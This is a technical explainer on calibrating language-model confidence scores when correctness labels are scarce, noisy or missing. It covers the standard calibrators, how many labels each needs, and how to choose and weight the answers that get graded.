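# Fitting confidence calibrators for language models with scarce, noisy or missing correctness labels

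## What is a confidence calibrator, and why does it need correctness labels?

A confidence calibrator is a small function that converts a language model's raw confidence in an answer into an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so users can't rely on fluency to decide whether to accept an answer, send it to a person for review, or have the model try again. A confidence score helps with that decision only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be correct, and raw scores are often too high. If only half of the answers with a raw confidence of 0.95 are correct, a calibrator maps 0.95 to 0.5.

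Fitting such a function requires a set of answers, each with its confidence and a correctness label, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. The rest of the procedure takes little work, and most of the difficulty in calibrating language models comes from labels that are scarce, wrong or missing.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 attached to one answer. One way to get a score is to average the probabilities the model computes for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Another is to ask the model in the prompt to state, as a probability, how sure it is. A third is to sample several answers to the same question and use the fraction that match the given answer, so an answer that appears in seven of ten attempts scores 0.7.

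The choice of score matters a good deal. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested several scores on mathematical word problems. Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% of the problems correctly on GSMHard, a difficult set. The average probability of the tokens in the final answer differed from the actual accuracy by 0.62 on average, while a score built from every token of the worked solution differed by 0.32. Once a model has written out a faulty derivation, the final number follows almost with certainty, so the answer's tokens have high probabilities even when the answer is wrong.

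A score is calibrated when it matches the frequency of being right. The usual illustration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: of 100 predictions made at 0.8, 80 should be correct. (In any particular hundred the count will wander by four or so either way.) Write $s$ for the score and $y$ for the correctness label, and the condition is

$$P(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

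### Three measures of error

Take $n$ answers with scores $s_i$ and labels $y_i$. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts them into $M$ bins of similar score, compares accuracy with average score in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Ten or fifteen bins of equal width are common. On small samples ECE comes out too high even for a perfectly calibrated score.

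The Brier score is the mean squared gap between score and label, and log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(s_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl[y_i \ln s_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-s_i)\bigr]$$

If 100 answers all have a score of 0.9 and 80 are correct, the ECE is 0.1, the Brier score is 0.17 and the log loss is 0.545. Changing every score to 0.8 reduces the ECE to zero, but the Brier score only to 0.16 and the log loss to 0.500. The remaining loss is there because right and wrong answers have the same score. Brier score and log loss reflect both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, while ECE measures only calibration. Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong answer with a score of 0.99 has a log loss of 4.6 but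 a Brier score of 0.98.

### The four standard calibrators

The first two formulas below use the logit of a score, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. They also use the logit's inverse, the logistic function $\sigma$.

Temperature scaling fits one parameter, $T$, and returns $\sigma(\text{logit}(s)/T)$. A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards one half. On multiple-choice questions, one can instead divide the logits by $T$, which are the raw numbers the model computes for each option before they become probabilities. Fitting $T$ this way requires an answer key, because the log loss is computed from the probability of the correct option.

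Platt scaling fits two parameters and returns $\sigma(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b)$. The second parameter, $b$, shifts all the scores up or down together.

Histogram binning divides the range of scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy observed in its bin, so it fits one number per bin.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the labels. The data determine the number, position and height of the steps, so the number of parameters is not fixed in advance.

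On image and document classifiers, Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with histogram binning, isotonic regression and extensions of Platt scaling that fit separate parameters for each class. They were surprised to find that temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, usually did as well as the more complex methods. This result does not fully hold for the confidence that language models express in words.

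### One recalibration from start to finish

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, ran the procedure on eleven small, publicly downloadable models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Nearly all studies of this kind follow the same steps.

1. Collect questions. Shen used two multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge, which holds grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options echo common misconceptions. From each, 200 questions went into the calibration set, and the remaining 1,271 and 617 were for testing.
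2. Collect answers. Each model answered each question once, with random sampling switched off.
3. Record scores. The prompt asked for an answer letter and a whole number for confidence, and Shen divided that number by 100.
4. Grade. A letter that matched the answer key got the label 1, any other letter 0.
5. Fit the map on the 200 scores and labels. Shen fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, choosing the temperature that minimised ECE (log loss is the more usual objective).
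6. Test. Shen applied each fitted map, unchanged, to the test questions and measured ECE there.

The split between steps 5 and 6 is essential because histogram binning has an ECE of exactly zero when measured on the same answers and bins used to set its values, however bad the model's confidence is.

Some of Shen's test results, with ECE before and after each map:

| | Gemma3-1B on ARC | Llama3.1-8B on ARC | Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-14B on ARC |
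|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.5% | 75.8% | 69.2% | 91.8% |
| ECE of the raw scores | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.211 | 0.023 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.262 | 0.114 | 0.080 | 0.033 |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| ECE after isotonic regression | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.028 |
| AUROC of the raw scores | 0.516 | 0.538 | 0.581 | 0.655 |

(AUROC measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

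Gemma3-1B was right about as often as a random guess but reported very high confidence. Platt scaling closed nearly all of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Temperature scaling could not, because dividing a score's logit by $T$ can move a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never past it. If a model always reports confidence above 0.5 and is right 25.5% of the time, no temperature can bring its ECE below 0.245. Qwen2.5-14B needed no recalibration on ARC, and all three maps made its calibration slightly worse, by a margin small enough to be noise.

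The large gains in the first three columns are partly due to model size. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, so the larger models look better calibrated mainly because their higher accuracy is closer to a stated confidence that hardly changes between models.

Calibrators can also improve token probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, Ma and colleagues reduced the ECE of the final answer's token probabilities from 0.62 to 0.064 with isotonic regression and to 0.091 with temperature scaling.

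### What the fitted map estimates

Squared error and log loss both reach their lowest expected value when the map returns, at each score, the share of answers with that score that carry the label 1. Call this share $q(s) = P(y=1 \mid s)$. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, split the Brier score of any map $g$ into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = N + I + E\bigl[(g(s) - q(s))^2\bigr]$$

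$N$ is the uncertainty that would remain even with full knowledge of the question and answer. $I$ is the variation between answers that the score does not capture, and the last term is the distance between the map and $q$. A calibrator can shrink only the last term. In the example of 100 answers at 0.9, that term is 0.01 and the other two add up to 0.16. Dey and colleagues suppose that the twenty wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours. Anyone who looked at the questions could then pick out the mistakes in advance, so the whole 0.16 is in $I$. Since all 100 answers share one score, no function of the score can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

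The $y$ in these formulas is the grader's label, so the calibrator estimates the probability that the grader marks an answer correct. This equals the probability that the answer is correct only if the grader is right. If a grader's only error is to reject a quarter of the correct answers at some score, a true probability of 0.8 becomes a fitted 0.6. Labels can also be misleading when they all agree with the answer key. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, all 817 questions listed the correct option first, so a program that always chose the first option would have had perfect accuracy. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program got 24.8%. Without the shuffle, a model that tended to choose the first option would have been marked correct because of that habit, and a calibrator fitted to those labels would have given its answers high confidence.

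Recalibration changes a model's confidence scores but not its answers. Gemma3-1B gets a quarter of the ARC questions right both before and after Platt scaling, but afterwards its scores reflect that low accuracy. Temperature scaling on the logits of a multiple-choice question also preserves the answer, because dividing every option's logit by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest.

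A calibrator that preserves order also cannot improve the separation of right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A strictly increasing map changes no comparison within a pair, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes the opposite extreme to the constant score, a model that returns slightly above 0.5 for every positive case and slightly below 0.5 for every negative one. This model separates the cases perfectly but is very badly calibrated. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about another model's internal state, found that calibrators fitted on half of the data gave nearly every confidence method a low ECE, including methods whose raw confidence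 was higher for wrong answers. After this calibration with labels, AUROC still distinguished the methods.

The guarantee that calibration preserves the ranking of scores has exceptions. Isotonic regression never reverses two scores but often merges them, and the ties can change AUROC a little. In Shen's experiments it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3. Platt scaling preserves order only if the slope $a$ is positive. It was positive in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and task, but Ma and colleagues report a slope of −0.30 for Qwen3-4B on SVAMP, an easier set of word problems. Because 94% of the answers were correct, that fit had few wrong answers to learn from. Temperature scaling preserves order when it acts on the single score, but it can reorder questions when it acts on the logits of several options. For example, a four-option question with probabilities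 0.50 and three times 0.167 has a higher top score than one with 0.48, 0.47, 0.03 and 0.02. At $T = 2$ their top scores become 0.37 and 0.41, which reverses their order.

Calibration is useful even when it doesn't change how answers are ranked, because it ties a confidence threshold to an error rate. A hospital that will tolerate one error in ten can accept answers with a calibrated confidence of 0.9 or higher, without studying how the model's raw scores behave.

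### Why labels run out

Correctness labels are scarce when marking answers takes expert time. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives mathematical problem solving and medical diagnosis as examples. Someone has to work through the problem or know the medicine before labeling an answer 1 or 0. This work is easy to overlook in multiple-choice datasets because whoever wrote the answer key already did it.

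Labels are wrong mostly because free-text answers have many valid wordings. Exact match, which accepts only a listed reference answer, marks "the FBI" wrong if the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation", an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for "Hazell" against "James Hazell". The model may well have been rightly confident in such an answer, but the wrong label makes it look overconfident. Reference lists also omit some correct answers, which are then counted as errors, as Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*.

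Correctness labels are missing when people use a model on a task that has no answer key. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, regard this as normal for language models, since people apply one model to many tasks without adapting it to any of them. A calibrator fitted on an earlier task may work poorly on a new one. Shen (2026) found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge, which barely changes the scores, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which lowers a stated confidence of 0.9 to about 0.56.

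## How many labeled answers does recalibration need?

The number of labels needed depends on how many parameters the calibrator estimates and how much error its user can accept. Temperature scaling estimates one parameter, and a few dozen labeled answers can bring it close to its best possible performance. A histogram with ten bins estimates ten parameters and needs several hundred labels. Checking that a fitted calibrator works can take more labels than fitting it.

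### The cost of one bin

Suppose that a model is right on 80% of the answers in one bin of scores, and that someone grades $n$ of those answers. The observed accuracy will miss 0.8 by an error whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$. Finding the bin's accuracy to within ±0.05 at 95% confidence therefore takes

$$n \ge \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246 \text{ labels.}$$

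Ten equally full bins need about 2,460 labels, ten times as many as one bin. If a user accepts a typical error of 0.05, the standard deviation only needs to be 0.05, which takes 64 labels per bin, or 640 in total.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, give a general rule that histogram binning with $B$ bins needs on the order of $B/\epsilon^2$ labels to reach a calibration error of $\epsilon$, measured as the root-mean-square gap between the stated probability and the actual accuracy at that probability. For ten bins and an error of 0.05, the rule gives 4,000 labels. The count above gave 640 because the rule drops constant factors, here the variance of a single label (0.16 when accuracy is 0.8). The rule is more useful for comparisons. Doubling the number of bins doubles the labels needed, since each label helps to estimate only the bin it falls in, and halving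 the error takes four times as many labels.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling avoid the factor $B$ because every label, whatever its score, helps estimate the same one or two parameters. They therefore need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, or 400 in this example. This lower count assumes that some curve of the chosen shape comes close to the true relation between score and accuracy.

Isotonic regression assumes less but can need more labels. *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026) assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises and that scores vary continuously. Under these assumptions, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee for the fitted map shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$, and isotonic regression achieves this rate. Bringing the squared error down to $0.05^2$ would take about 8,000 labels, again with constants ignored. Real cases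 can be much easier than this worst case. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression came close to Platt scaling with 200 labels, probably because the models stated few distinct confidence values, which left few levels to estimate.

### Fitting a curve before binning

Kumar and colleagues wanted a calibrator that needs as few labels as Platt scaling but whose error can be measured. Platt scaling outputs a continuous range of probabilities, so hardly any two answers share one, and the accuracy at a single probability can't be observed. Researchers usually group the outputs into bins to estimate the error, but within a bin, probabilities that are too high and too low cancel out. Kumar and colleagues proved that the binned estimate never exceeds the true error. They fitted Platt scaling on 20,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and measured its calibration error on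 25,000 others. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

Their scaling-binning calibrator splits the calibration set into three parts.

1. Fit a curve, such as Platt's, to the scores and labels in the first part.
2. Pass the scores in the second part through the curve, and place the bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of outputs.
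3. Pass the scores in the third part through the curve, and average the outputs in each bin. A new answer receives the average of the bin it falls in.

Histogram binning averages the labels in each bin, while the third step averages the curve's outputs, which vary much less. In a bin with an accuracy of 0.8, the labels are 0 or 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.4. Outputs spread evenly between 0.78 and 0.82 have a standard deviation of 0.012. With 100 answers in the bin, the typical sampling error is 0.04 for the average label and about 0.001 for the average output.

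As a result, the number of bins adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it. That number is on the order of $1/\epsilon^2 + B$, or 410 in the example, compared with 4,000 for histogram binning. The full theorem includes factors of $\log B$, which raise the 410 to about 940 before constants. It guarantees a squared calibration error of at most twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus $\epsilon^2$.

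Kumar and colleagues count the samples in all three parts, but the second and third steps don't use labels, so only the first part has to be graded. This helps with language models, whose answers are much easier to generate than to grade.

"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" tested scaling-binning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each of 100 trials drew 1,000 calibration images from the 10,000 in the validation set and measured the error on all 10,000. With 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. On simulated data, the squared error of histogram binning grew almost in proportion to the number of bins, while that of scaling-binning hardly changed. Doubling the number of samples halved the squared error of both.

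### Checking calibration can cost more than fitting

The upward bias of ECE on small samples can be large. Take a perfectly calibrated model, 100 labels, ten bins of ten answers each, and an accuracy near 0.8 in every bin. The observed accuracy in a bin of ten has a standard deviation of 0.126, so it misses the stated confidence by about 0.10 on average even though there is no real gap. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so a bin that came out too high cannot offset one that came out too low. The model shows an ECE of about 0.10 by chance alone. With $p$ for the accuracy, the general formula is

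$$\text{ECE by chance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,B}{n}}$$

At the same accuracy and with ten bins, chance ECE is still 0.032 with 1,000 labels. Reducing it to 0.02 takes about 2,500 labels, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 10,000.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, Shen reports a calibration error of 0.030 after Platt scaling and 0.042 after isotonic regression. If the 617 test answers were split equally among five bins, with the model's 69% accuracy in each, a perfectly calibrated score would still show an error of about 0.033 from sampling noise. Neither result is therefore clear evidence of remaining miscalibration, and the difference between them is weak evidence that Platt scaling works better.

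Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, simulated this chance level for Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They sorted 1,065 questions into four groups by question type and number of options, then randomly marked each answer correct with probability equal to its confidence, which makes the confidence perfectly calibrated. In the smallest group, with 25 questions, 5% of the simulated ECEs exceeded 0.195, so the measured ECE of 0.154 could be due to chance. In the largest group, with 681 questions, the same threshold was 0.052, and the measured ECE of 0.054 was just above it.

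Subtracting $\hat y(1-\hat y)/(n_b-1)$ from the squared gap in each bin corrects the estimate of squared calibration error for chance, where $\hat y$ is the observed accuracy and $n_b$ the number of answers in the bin. In the example with 100 labels, chance adds 0.016 to each squared gap on average, and the subtracted term also averages 0.016. Meteorologists introduced this estimator, and Kumar and colleagues proved that it needs fewer labels than the uncorrected one. If the true error is 0.05 over ten bins, estimating its square to within 50% takes on the order of 4,000 labels without the correction and about 1,260 with it, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same rough count, fitting the scaling-binning calibrator takes 410. For ECE, which uses absolute values, Kumar and colleagues offer only a heuristic correction without a guarantee.

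When labels are few, cross-fitting lets every label serve for both fitting and testing. Khan and Misri split their questions into five parts, fitted the calibrator on four, applied it to the fifth, and rotated until every answer had a confidence from a calibrator fitted without it. Cross-fitting does not remove the chance component of ECE.

### Experiments that vary the number of labels

In an early test, reported in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) gave each calibrator only five held-out questions per task, because they thought this was closer to real use. They tested Llama-2-Chat 70B on seven tasks, ranging from commonsense reasoning to sentiment classification. They made prompts from every possible ordering of the five questions, which produced many confidence values, but all from the same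 five questions. They fitted temperature scaling and kernel density estimation, which smooths the confidence values of right and wrong answers into two separate curves and compares their heights.

Neither method calibrated the model well on all tasks. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, both made its calibration worse. A temperature of 2.5 for every task, taken from earlier work, was a strong baseline, though the best temperature can vary widely between tasks.

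He and colleagues blame the small number of examples, because accuracy on them may be far from accuracy on the whole task. A model that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting five independent questions all right. If it does, the log loss on those five keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero, so the fit makes an overconfident model even more confident. The chance of getting every question right falls to 11% with ten questions and 1% with twenty.

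Khan and Misri varied how many questions per group each calibrator could use. They repeated each setting over eight random draws and averaged the ECE of the four groups, weighting each group equally. Before recalibration, this average was 0.143.

- Temperature scaling reached 0.089 with 10 labeled questions per group and only 0.078 with up to 320.
- Platt scaling needed 20 to get below 65% of the starting value (about 0.093). From 40 on it did better than temperature scaling, and it ended at 0.046.
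- Histogram binning needed 40 to get below the same mark. Their code allows at most one bin per ten questions, so the histogram had only four bins at that size.
- Isotonic regression needed 80.

These results come from one small data set, in which a language model wrote and labeled the questions. The counts per group are upper limits. Two of the four groups had only 89 and 25 questions in all, so 320 applies only to the largest group. Temperature scaling's good results with few labels also depend on the kind of label. Khan and Misri fitted it with the correct option marked for each question, which gives more information than marking the model's answer right or wrong, especially with twelve options. The result for Platt scaling also depends on the measure. Khan and Misri report log loss and Brier score for only one division into folds, and there temperature scaling was slightly better than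 Platt scaling on both (log loss 0.508 against 0.534, Brier score 0.169 against 0.170).

The number of labels alone can be misleading when one outcome is rare. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), a study of how well emotion labels carry over from one data set to another, tested recalibration with 25, 50 and 100 labels from the new data set. On XED, about 50 random labels worked nearly as well as the full development set. GoEmotions needed larger random samples because many of its emotions are rare, and small samples often contained no examples of them. When samples were guaranteed to include both outcomes, 25 labels were nearly enough on GoEmotions too. On BRIGHTER, the remaining error hardly changed as the sample grew, so a shortage of labels was not the cause.

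The same problem arises with correctness labels when a model is very accurate. If 95% of its answers are right, a random sample of 25 answers will contain no wrong ones 28% of the time, and a sample of 50 will contain none 8% of the time. A calibrator fitted on such a sample can only learn that the model is always right. The negative Platt slope on SVAMP also came from a sample with few wrong answers. Khan and Misri found a related failure when the fitting procedure had no limit on step size. Platt's slope reached 79,820 for a group whose scores almost separated right answers from wrong ones. Choosing which answers to grade can help.

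*MedJev* (2026) reports the longest series of label counts, from 25 to 1,000, for a model that estimates patient outcomes without training on local data. For deaths in hospital, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03 with 50 labels. With 200 labels, ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no patient benchmarks. The paper also compares the model with two supervised models trained from scratch on the same labels. Improving the original model's probabilities took fewer labels than training a new predictor. For some outcomes, however, a supervised model with enough labels ranked patients better, and recalibration could not improve the original model's ranking. For deaths in hospital, neither supervised model matched the original model's ranking at any label count tried.

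None of these four experiments graded free-text answers. The arithmetic of fitting is the same there, but the labels are less reliable.

### Where the figure of 50 labels comes from

Roitman (2026) writes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practical guide to fast decision models, that as few as 50 labeled examples recover most of the calibration quality in a new domain, and credits "Li and Yang" with showing this. The reference list names H. Li and M. Yang and gives a title about fifty labels, but the identifier beside it belongs to the paper by Xiaoyu Li and Chiwun Yang discussed above. That paper has a different title and proves how error shrinks as labels and questions increase. None of the results it lists gives 50 as a sufficient number. Roitman also estimates that 50 to 200 labels usually close 80 to 90% of the calibration gap, but cites no experiment for this.

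Fifty labels were enough on one task in *MedJev* because the initial error was so large, with an ECE of 0.286. If a model's true accuracy is 0.8, the overall accuracy measured on 50 answers is off by 0.045 on average, and by more than 0.11 about one time in twenty. This error is small compared with an ECE of 0.286, but about as large as an ECE of 0.05. If a model's ECE is already that low, recalibrating it on 50 labels could easily make its calibration worse.

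### Bias that more labels do not remove

A calibrator with few parameters varies little from one calibration set to another, but it can represent only a narrow range of maps from raw to calibrated confidence. If none of these maps fits well, more labels help find the best one but can't remove the bias that remains.

The extreme case is Gemma3-1B, whose ECE no temperature could bring below 0.245. Khan and Misri found a less obvious case in Laya, which was overconfident on questions with twelve options and underconfident on those with three to five. The first group needed its temperature multiplied by 4.20 and the second by 0.75. A single multiplier of 2.43, fitted on all the data, raised overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, while fitting one temperature per group lowered it to 0.039. Each group then needs its own labels, so ten per group means forty in total.

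More flexible maps can instead overfit. In Khan and Misri's data, average ECE was higher on held-out questions than on the questions used for fitting, by 0.108 for isotonic regression, 0.059 for histogram binning and 0.043 for Platt scaling. It was no higher for temperature scaling.

Log loss gives a rough rule for when to add another parameter. On large samples, a well-chosen curve with $k$ parameters fitted to $n$ labels has an expected log loss about $k/(2n)$ above that of the best curve of its kind. A second parameter therefore adds about $1/(2n)$, which is 0.01 at 50 labels and 0.0025 at 200. Suppose the best temperature still returns 0.85 where the accuracy is 0.80. This error adds 0.009 to the log loss at any sample size, so a second parameter that corrects it reduces the expected log loss from about 55 labels on. Khan and Misri's crossover at 40 is close to this, although they measured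 ECE.

The ranges in the table are rough estimates of how many labeled answers it takes to reach a calibration error of about 0.05, using answers sampled at random from the task itself and no help from related tasks. The range for temperature scaling assumes that someone marks the correct option.

| Calibrator | Rough number of labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 to 50 | Near its floor at 10 per group in Khan and Misri; unreliable at 5 per task in He and colleagues |
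| Platt scaling | 50 to 200, with both right and wrong answers among them | ECE of about 0.03 at 50 labels on one task in *MedJev*, and 0.014 to 0.064 at 200 across tasks; 25 to 50 on two data sets in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, if both outcomes occur |
| Scaling-binning | As for the curve inside it, plus ungraded answers for the bins | Theory and image experiments with 1,000 samples in Kumar and colleagues |
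| Histogram binning, ten bins | 500 to 1,000 | 64 labels per bin for a typical error of 0.05; 40 per group gave a partial gain with four bins in Khan and Misri |
| Isotonic regression | 200 to 1,000, more if scores vary continuously | ECE of 0.028 to 0.042 at 200 labels in Shen; 80 per group for a partial gain in Khan and Misri; about 8,000 in the worst case by the rate in Li and Yang |

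## Which answers should be labeled when only a few can be?

People fitting a calibrator often have scores for thousands of answers but time to grade only about a hundred. Grading a random hundred is a safe choice. Oversampling the answers whose correctness is hardest to predict can give equally precise results with fewer labels, but the calculations must then correct for the oversampling. How much to oversample depends on whether the labels will be used to measure accuracy, fit a curve or set a threshold.

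### Random, stratified and active selection

Random sampling picks every answer with the same probability. The sample tends to resemble the full set, even in ways nobody measured, so the same labels can be used to estimate accuracy and ECE and to fit any calibrator. Random sampling works poorly when wrong answers are rare, because a small sample may contain none.

Stratified sampling groups the answers by confidence score, fixes the number of labels for each group, and picks answers at random within it. Every range of scores gets some labels, which helps in estimating accuracy at each level of confidence. How much this improves on simple random sampling depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma3-1B's stated confidence barely separated them on ARC-Challenge, so groups based on it would all have nearly the same accuracy, and stratifying would help almost not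 at all.

Active selection uses the labels collected so far to choose the next answer to grade, usually where the current calibrator is least certain. For fitting a calibrator, the relevant uncertainty is in the estimated accuracy at a given score, rather than in whether a single answer is correct. Suppose that 100 labels at scores near 0.6 give an accuracy of 0.5, and 10 labels at scores near 0.95 give an accuracy of 0.9. Single answers are harder to predict near 0.6, but one more label reduces the variance of the accuracy estimate about 33 times as much near 0.95. Active selection can go wrong early if the first few answers graded in some score range all happen to be correct, because the method may then treat its estimate there as certain and stop grading that range.

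### The best division for measuring accuracy

Let stratum $h$ hold a share $W_h$ of all answers and have accuracy $p_h$. A single label there has standard deviation $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. With $n_h$ random labels in each stratum, the estimate of overall accuracy and its variance are

$$\hat A = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat A) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}$$

One more label in stratum $h$ lowers the variance by about $W_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h^2$. If this amount is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label to the stratum with the larger amount improves the estimate. At the best division the amounts are equal, which requires

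$$n_h \propto W_h\,\sigma_h$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. With $n$ labels in total, the variance is then $(\sum_h W_h\sigma_h)^2/n$.

Suppose 80% of answers have high scores and an accuracy of 0.95, while the other 20% have low scores and an accuracy of 0.5. The standard deviations of correctness are 0.218 and 0.5, and multiplying each by its group's share of answers gives 0.174 and 0.100. Labels should be split in proportion to these products, so the high-score group gets 64% and the low-score group 36%. Overall accuracy is 0.86, and 100 labels split this way estimate it with a typical error of 0.027. A plain average over randomly chosen answers would need 160 labels to do as well.

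Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, but rough guesses are good enough. An equal split of the 100 labels gives a typical error of 0.028. The error grows when one group gets too few labels. With 97 labels for the high-score group and 3 for the low-score group, it rises to 0.060, much worse than with random sampling.

### Fitting a curve or setting a threshold

A calibrator needs the accuracy of each group separately. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, measure the error of such a set of estimates by weighting each group's squared error by its share. The quantity to minimise is then $\sum_h W_h\sigma_h^2/n_h$, with $W_h$ instead of $W_h^2$, and the best division becomes

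$$n_h \propto \sqrt{W_h}\,\sigma_h$$

In the example, 47% of the labels go to the high-score group and 53% to the low-score group. Small groups get more labels than before because combining the groups no longer shrinks the errors in their estimated accuracy.

| Division of 100 labels (high-score / low-score) | Typical error of overall accuracy | Typical error of the group accuracies |
|---|---|---|
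| Random, about 80 / 20, plain average | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| Stratified in proportion to size, 80 / 20 | 0.030 | 0.055 |
| Best for overall accuracy, 64 / 36 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
| Best for the curve, 47 / 53 | 0.029 | 0.042 |

For Platt scaling, the labels should cover well-separated scores, because labels from a narrow range give an imprecise estimate of the slope. If accuracy at the lowest scores is 0.5, the best split under the usual criterion for estimating two parameters jointly is half of the labels there and half where accuracy is about 0.92. This design assumes that the curve has the right shape. Labels at only two points can't show whether the curve bends differently in between, so some should go elsewhere.

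Setting a single threshold can call for the opposite allocation of labels. Suppose a user wants at least 90% of accepted answers to be correct, and a few labels have already ruled out the low-score group. The user still needs to know whether the high-score group meets the target. If all 100 labels go to that group and show an accuracy of 0.95, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.907, which is high enough. With only 64 labels and the same accuracy, the lower end drops to 0.897, below the target.

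The user might instead require that each accepted answer have at least a 0.9 probability of being correct. The useful labels are then those for answers with scores near the point where accuracy crosses 0.9. If accuracy there rises by 0.0125 for each 0.01 increase in score, 50 labels near that point are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 0.042, and so the threshold score to within about 0.034.

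### Why unequal selection needs weights

When some answers are more likely to be graded than others, the plain average of the labels can differ from the average over the full set. In the example, the full-set average is 0.86, but splitting the labels 64 to 36 between high-score and low-score answers gives a plain average of 0.79. Grading only low-score answers gives 0.5.

The correction divides each label by the probability $\pi_i$ that answer $i$ would enter the sample $S$:

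$$\hat A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

An answer sampled with probability $\pi_i = 0.1$ appears in about one sample in ten and gets a weight of 10 when it does, so its average weight is 1. Fitting a calibrator uses the same weights, multiplying each sampled answer's log loss by $1/\pi_i$.

The weights matter more for a calibrator when the selection is more extreme. Suppose the high-score answers all score 0.99 and the low-score answers all score 0.80. Fitting temperature scaling on the full set gives $T = 1.72$ and calibrated scores of 0.94 and 0.69. Fitting it without weights on the 64 to 36 sample changes this only slightly, to $T = 1.89$ and scores of 0.92 and 0.68. But fitting it only on low-score answers, half of which are wrong, makes $T$ grow without limit, so the calibrator returns 0.5 for every answer, including the high-score answers, which are right 95% of the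 time.

Histogram binning avoids this problem when selection depends only on the score, because answers labeled at random within a bin still give an estimate of that bin's accuracy. The problem remains when people choose to grade disputed answers, such as those on which two graders disagree. Suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.9. Twenty are disputed and have an accuracy of 0.4, and the other eighty have an accuracy of 0.95, so the true accuracy at that score is 0.84. Grading only the disputed answers would make the calibrator map 0.9 to 0.4. Grading all twenty plus a random twenty of the rest would give 0.675 on average without weights. Giving each graded undisputed answer a weight of 4 would restore the average to 0.84.

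Weights can't repair a sample that leaves out some answers entirely, since $1/\pi_i$ is then undefined. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, therefore give every answer a minimum selection probability. They pick answers one at a time without replacement and use weights designed for that procedure. Suppose the $m$-th of $M$ labels goes to an answer that had probability $q_m$ of being chosen, from a pool of $N$. Random sampling would have given that answer the probability $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$, because $N-m+1$ answers were still ungraded. The weight is

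$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m - q_m}{q_m}$$

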